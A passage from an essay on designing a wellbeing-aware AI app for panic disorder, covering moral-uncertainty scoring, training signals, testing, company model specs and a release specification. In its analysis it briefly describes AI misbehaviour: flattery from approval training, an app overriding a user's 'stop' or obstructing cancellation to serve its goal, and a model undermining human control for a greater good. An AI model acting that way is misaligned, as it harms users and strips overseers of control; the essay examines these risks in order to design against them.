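Choosing full damping over user control gains 1 point if hedonism is right and loses 5 on average if it is wrong. Full damping therefore has the higher expected score only if *h*, the probability that hedonism is right, is above five sixths, or about 83 percent.

Full damping needs much less support for hedonism to beat no damping, which scores 4h + 5.5(1 − h). It scores higher once *h* is above three sevenths, or about 43 percent. So a company that was evenly divided between hedonism and its rivals, and never considered offering user control, would choose full damping for everyone. Looking for better options may therefore matter more than deciding whether hedonism is right.

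### When the scores share no common unit

These calculations treat a point of pleasure as equal to a point on a list of goods, and critics object that nothing makes them equal. If a hedonist scores a life 8 and a list theorist scores it 2, the hedonist is rating how good the life feels and the list theorist is rating how many good things it contains. They disagree about which quantity matters rather than how large it is, so averaging their scores may be like averaging a temperature and a weight.

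One reply is that some options can be compared without a common unit. User control scores higher than no damping on all three accounts, so we can prefer it without knowing how much a point on one account is worth on another.

For the other comparisons, the company can check how much the unit affects the ranking. Suppose a point of pleasure is worth *k* points on the other scales. With equal confidence, the totals are 4k + 11 for no damping, 8k + 5 for full damping and 7k + 15 for user control. Full damping scores higher than no damping once *k* is above 1.5, so a modest change in the unit can reverse their order. It scores higher than user control only if *k* is above 10.

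Another reply is to rescale each account's scores so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, which gives every account the same range. User control then scores 0.75 on pleasure and 1 on the other two accounts. Full damping scores 1 on pleasure and 0 on the other two, so it wins only if confidence in hedonism is above 0.8. But the result depends on which options are compared. If the company drops the no-damping option, user control becomes the worst option for pleasure and its score there falls to 0. Full damping then wins if confidence in hedonism is above 0.5, even though nobody has learned anything new about either policy.

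The moral parliament, which Anderson and colleagues mention as a possible starting point, replaces the sum with bargaining among imaginary delegates, who represent each theory in proportion to the company's confidence in it. The hedonist delegates might accept user control, since it gives them most of what they want, in exchange for support on another question. But someone has to write the parliament's rules, and a simple majority vote would let delegates for a theory with 51 percent of the seats ignore the rest.

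None of these replies supplies the missing unit, but the average can still show which assumptions would change the decision. In this case, it favours full damping over user control only if the company is nearly certain of hedonism or uses a very large unit of pleasure. Otherwise, the company could choose user control with some assurance.

### Letting users define flourishing

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They want that flourishing to be "user-authored", with much of the decision about what to support left to the people the system serves. One person might want a system that simply follows instructions, while another might ask for one that holds them to their long-term goals. The paper distinguishes guidance from imposition by whether the user authorised it.

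Laukkonen and colleagues also describe pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and the exercise of human capacities as interacting parts of a good life, and decline to choose among them. This differs from dividing confidence between rival theories. A company that is unsure whether hedonism or an objective list theory is correct thinks one of them may be completely wrong, while Laukkonen and colleagues treat each as partly right. The calculations can look the same, but new evidence against hedonism would lower the weight on pleasure only for the company.

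Anderson and colleagues leave more to the provider, which defines and trains the wellbeing mode. The user decides whether to use it and in what role. This approach is easier to test because every user of the mode gets roughly the same objective. Laukkonen and colleagues' approach fits individuals better, but it requires people to know what they want and the system to understand them.

Calm may not be what Leila cares about most, even if she says she wants it. Edelman and colleagues point out that learning what someone values requires asking about particular trade-offs. The app could ask whether she would rather reach her mother's house shaken or stay at home relaxed. If her goal is the visit, a system that kept her calm at home would fail her. The app should record her answer before it changes how she feels, show it to her, and let her revise it. Otherwise, after a year of calming, she might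 come to want only what the app provides.

### Choose measures, and keep some out of training

To cover all three accounts, the company could ask users how they felt over whole days and whether, after some time without the app, they are glad they used it. It could also record whether they see their friends, travel freely and still feel delighted by good news.

Long-term outcomes take time to appear, so Laukkonen and colleagues suggest looking for early signs that predict them. One is a change in people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. Another is whether the system helps someone complete a task and learn to do it alone. If Leila needs less guidance on her tenth journey than on her first, she is probably learning, but if she needs more, she may be coming to depend on the app.

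An early sign may stop predicting the outcome once the company trains on it, so the company should keep some measures out of training and use them only in the final trial. If users' confidence rises during training but they still avoid as many places as before in the trial, confidence no longer predicts the outcome.

### Set limits the system may not trade away

A company can discourage an action with a penalty in the score or forbid it outright. A penalty suits minor harms, such as interrupting someone's music, because a large benefit can reasonably outweigh them. A penalty isn't enough to protect refusals, because the app would still override Leila's "stop" whenever calming her added more points than the penalty subtracted.

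A model trained not to do something can still do it in new situations, so the company should enforce the most important limits with ordinary software outside the model. The stop button should cut off the sound directly, without relying on the model to stop.

Too many fixed rules can also do harm. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* reports an example from the AI company Anthropic: "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics." Anthropic argues that a model trained on this rule might learn to put following rules ahead of helping people. Leila may already have a therapist, and she doesn't need to be told to find one during an attack. Fixed rules work best for actions that the company can define precisely and would want to forbid in almost every case, while judgement works better for the rest.

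Most of the limits come from the six questions about respect. The app must stop when the user says so, tell no comforting falsehoods, leave other emotions alone, and never change how other people come across. It also needs a medical limit, because a panic attack can feel like a heart attack. The app must not assure someone with new chest pain that it is only panic.

The assistant's role, the "how" in Anderson and colleagues' scheme, belongs here too. They suggest letting users choose between a concierge, which does what they ask, a collaborator, which thinks with them, and a coach, which challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it must give a short reason based on the user's goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it. If Leila has chosen the coach and wants to skip a journey, the app can remind her that she was hoping to see her mother. If she still says no, it drops the subject.

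### Choose the training signal

The easiest signal to collect is approval, which companies measure by asking people which of two answers they prefer. It works for tasks whose success people can judge at once, such as summarising a document, but it encourages flattery in personal advice.

A company can also train a model on written principles. In one such method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and the company trains it on the results. The principles are public and easy to revise. But Laukkonen and colleagues warn that when two principles conflict, the AI judge resolves the conflict in a way nobody can inspect. For example, "support the user" and "be honest" conflict whenever a comforting answer is doubtful. Edelman and colleagues add that developers who rely on text end up patching vague principles whenever one fails in a new situation.

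Anderson and colleagues describe three further signals, which reward what a conversation leads to. To show why these are needed, they give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a possible romantic partner's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but repeated over several weeks it can stop the person from facing the situation. A rater who sees one exchange at a time will never mark it down.

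| Signal | What the company rewards | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers in each reply | Habits that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view | Cheap and immediate | The link to later wellbeing needs checking |
| Predicted outcome | Replies that improve a model's forecast of how things will turn out | Spreads credit across a long conversation | The forecast can be wrong |
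| Comparison of whole conversations | Conversations that end in less regret or more clarity | Uses the outcome itself | Slow and expensive to collect |

The markers also include helping someone live with uncertainty and supporting them emotionally without endorsing their beliefs. A company could score a model's replies on all of these today, but a model can invite Leila to consider her husband's view in every reply without helping her.

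Forecasts help with credit assignment, which means working out which replies in a long conversation deserve credit for the result. Suppose a model predicts how clearly the person with the uncertain romance will see the situation in a month, on a scale from 0 to 10. The forecast is 4 before the conversation, 5 after the first reply and 3 after the second. A month after the third and last reply, the person reports a 7. If the reward for each reply is the change it brings, with the person's report used as the final forecast, the rewards are +1, −2 and +4. They add up to 3, the final report minus the starting forecast.

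The middle forecasts cancel out, so they help the system learn faster without changing which way of talking is best. This depends on the company collecting the real report at the end. If it uses a forecast there too, it trains the system to get high forecasts. Anderson and colleagues note that the method helps assign credit but can't supply the goal, so someone still has to decide that clarity is the right outcome.

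Comparing whole conversations avoids credit assignment, because the company prefers the conversations that turned out better. But a hundred replies may yield only one comparison, weeks later. People's answers can also mislead, since a system that made them easier to please would leave them with fewer regrets.

Anderson and colleagues propose combining these signals with separate targets for truthfulness, helpfulness and users' control over their own decisions, and setting firm limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. They have not built this design, so nobody yet knows how well the parts work together.

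### Test before release

Most published tests examine the model's answers, because answers are easy to collect. Laukkonen and colleagues report that tests such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark mostly consist of single questions and answers. Others test moral reasoning. Delphi predicts people's moral judgements, though Laukkonen and colleagues caution that the people who provided its data were fairly similar to one another. MoReBench uses experts' marking schemes to assess the reasoning a model gives under five ethical frameworks, and more than one conclusion may be acceptable.

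These tests can show that a model can recognize good advice, but not that the advice leaves people better off. For example, people in the study by Luettgau and colleagues followed an AI's personal advice, but their wellbeing did not improve. A test of single answers can't detect that, and it would also miss dependence. If Leila asks thirty times in a month whether she is about to faint, each calm and accurate reply might earn full marks, even though the pattern suggests that she can no longer manage without asking.

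Anderson and colleagues call for tests over many exchanges to check whether a user's beliefs harden or their reliance on the model grows. They would also test whether a model can comfort someone without agreeing with them. The company could have an actor tell the app that the fear proves trains are dangerous. A good reply would take the fear seriously but dispute the conclusion.

After that, the app needs a trial with real users, half of them randomly assigned to receive it. The company should require evidence that the app doesn't meaningfully reduce happiness. Finding no significant loss isn't enough, since the trial may have been too small to detect one. Suppose happiness scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 50 people in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.4, so the result is uncertain by about 0.8 points either way. Even if the two groups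 score the same, the trial can't rule out a loss of half a point. With 200 in each group, the uncertainty is about 0.4, and the app can pass if the measured loss is no more than 0.1, because the true loss is then unlikely to exceed half a point.

Detecting rare harms requires testing far more people. If none of the 200 users has a serious crisis, the true rate could still be about 1.5 percent, because at that rate roughly 5 percent of 200-person tests would include no crises. Among 100,000 customers, that rate would mean about 1,500 crises.

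### Monitor and revise

For this reason, monitoring has to continue after release. Anderson and colleagues list patterns to look for in a user's conversations: repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, rising distress, disruption to sleep or work, and dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. They recommend that the assistant respond gradually. It might slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different role, and suggest outside help only if things get worse.

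Finding such patterns requires reading the conversations, which puts privacy at risk. Leila's phone could do much of this by itself and show the result only to her. The company would receive less data, but she would have less reason to hide how she is doing.

The company should also repeat its tests, using the same scenarios, whenever it updates the underlying model. Otherwise an update could change how often the app challenges users without the company noticing. The company should compare results across groups of users, because the average could stay the same even if the app became blunter with older users and more flattering to younger ones.

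When results are disappointing, a company may be tempted to redefine wellbeing until the app succeeds. It can guard against this by running the old measures alongside the new ones for at least one trial. It should also consult the people affected, including those who gave up on the app. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a larger consultation by OpenAI, which surveyed more than a thousand people around the world about its rules for model behaviour. OpenAI changed some rules that people disagreed with and rejected other proposals as too risky.

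### What developers tell their models

Developers of general-purpose assistants have already had to decide how far a model should look after its users. In its constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic asks for "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", without paternalism or dishonesty. Claude should avoid flattery and not encourage people to use it more than is good for them. Anthropic writes that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Claude can also support someone who relies on it emotionally, but it should show that it cares about the person having other support too.

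The test of endorsement on reflection is close to an informed-preference account. Anthropic also says it wants people to leave conversations "feeling better off", but rewarding that feeling alone would be risky because flattery also produces it.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on choice. It aims "to maximize users' autonomy" where that is safe and feasible, according to the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says models should help people "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. The company does intervene a little for users' own good. According to *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, and a council of experts helps the company define healthy use. Laukkonen and colleagues say that a December 2025 update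 told the models to "love humanity" and "be warm".

If Leila asked for calming words before every train journey, a model following either company's rules could provide them. If she had also said that she wanted to manage without help, Anthropic's rules would give Claude a reason to bring that up. A model following OpenAI's rules, which emphasize autonomy, could also bring it up as part of understanding her goals, but the decision would be more clearly hers. These documents describe what the companies intend, and a model may behave differently.

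### The case for leaving wellbeing to the person

The company could avoid most of these difficulties by not giving the app a wellbeing objective. The app would do what Leila asked, within fixed limits, and she would decide what was good for her. She can tell immediately whether it followed an instruction, but it takes months to tell whether it improved her life. The company would also have no wellbeing score for the app to manipulate and no disputed theory to defend.

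There is also a safety argument for training models only to follow instructions. In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, a commenter reports that some people prefer OpenAI's approach because they see it as simply training models to obey, and they worry that a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it should undermine human control for the greater good. A small-scale example is an app whose goal is Leila's recovery. If users who cancel tend to relapse, making it hard for her to cancel would serve that goal, whereas an app that only follows instructions would let her cancel.

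However, a model still has to learn to follow instructions, and training it on users' ratings rewards it for pleasing people. Instructions are also often unclear. "Help me get through this journey" could mean "take the fear away" or "help me stay while it passes", and to choose between them, an app needs some idea of what would be good for the user. Laukkonen and colleagues compare such a system to a doctor, who gives people advice they couldn't have given themselves but leaves the final choice to them.

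Anderson and colleagues respond to four objections to their proposal. One is that training on preferences is the right default, because a model that pursued people's long-term good would feel intrusive and drive them away. They answer that the default can stay, since they propose only an additional mode. That is fair, but the people flattery harms most may be the least likely to switch the new mode on.

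Supporters of wellbeing objectives agree with critics that long-term wellbeing is hard to measure and that following up with users threatens their privacy. But they reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which affect people's lives without anyone checking how. They want users to volunteer for follow-up and companies to collect as little data as possible. This is a strong argument for measuring wellbeing, but it doesn't show that the measurements are good enough to train on.

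They respond to the charge of paternalism by arguing that users choose the mode, see the reasons for what it does, and can overrule it or switch it off. They concede that defaults, labels and screen design can still steer people, and say that someone should audit these too.

The last objection is that companies can solve the problem with better menus, reminders and settings, without changing the training. Anderson and colleagues think a model trained for approval would keep undermining these features. They are probably right about open-ended conversation, where a flattering model can undo a reminder in its next sentence. Design can achieve more in a narrow app, where ordinary software can control when the model speaks and which exercises it offers.

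For Leila's app, the best solution is to measure wellbeing without rewarding the app for it. The company can train the app to follow each user's settings accurately, and use wellbeing results only to decide whether to release it. Training then doesn't reward the app for distorting the results. The company still has an incentive to distort them, so an independent group should run the trial. This approach is harder to apply to a general assistant, because people ask it about their marriages and careers, and no list of settings covers those questions. A carefully tested optional mode is more attractive for that kind of assistant.

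### A specification for the user-controlled system

The company should agree on the numbers below with clinicians and patients before the trial begins, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help adults with panic disorder get through attacks and return to places they avoid |
| Whose wellbeing | The user's, with fixed limits to protect other people |
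| Period | Three months of use and three months afterwards |
| Account of wellbeing | Equal confidence in pleasure, informed preference and a list of goods, with results reported separately for each |
| What the app does | When the user asks, it guides their breathing, explains the sensations truthfully, or keeps them company while the fear passes |
| Control | The user chooses the kind of help and can stop it at once. Permission lapses after 30 days, and the app asks about renewal only after a week without use |
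| Limits | No action on grief, anger, joy or justified fear; no falsehoods; no assurance that new chest pain is panic; no data for employers or insurers; no changes to anyone's messages or voice |
| Training signal | Clinicians' judgements of whether the app followed the user's settings and gave accurate information. No reward for lower heart rates, calmer voices, high ratings or time spent in the app |
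| Measures for the trial | Panic attacks, places avoided, happiness and distress over whole days, response to good news, relationships, and the user's verdict after time without the app |
| Trial | An independent group assigns 400 volunteers at random, half to the app and half to their usual care, and keeps individual answers from the company |
| After release | Repeat the tests at every model update, publish the number of users who got worse, and withdraw the app if a later result would have stopped its release |

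Any one of these results stops the release:

- The stop button fails even once in 10,000 attempts.
- The app starts calming someone who hasn't asked, in any test involving anger, grief, joy, exercise or real danger.
- The app tells a test user with new chest pain that it is only panic.
- After six months, people with the app avoid as many places as people without it, or more.
- The trial can't rule out a loss of half a point, on a scale from 0 to 10, in everyday happiness or in how much good news lifts people.
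- Clearly more people get much worse with the app than without it.
- Three months after they stop using the app, more than one user in five wishes they had never started.
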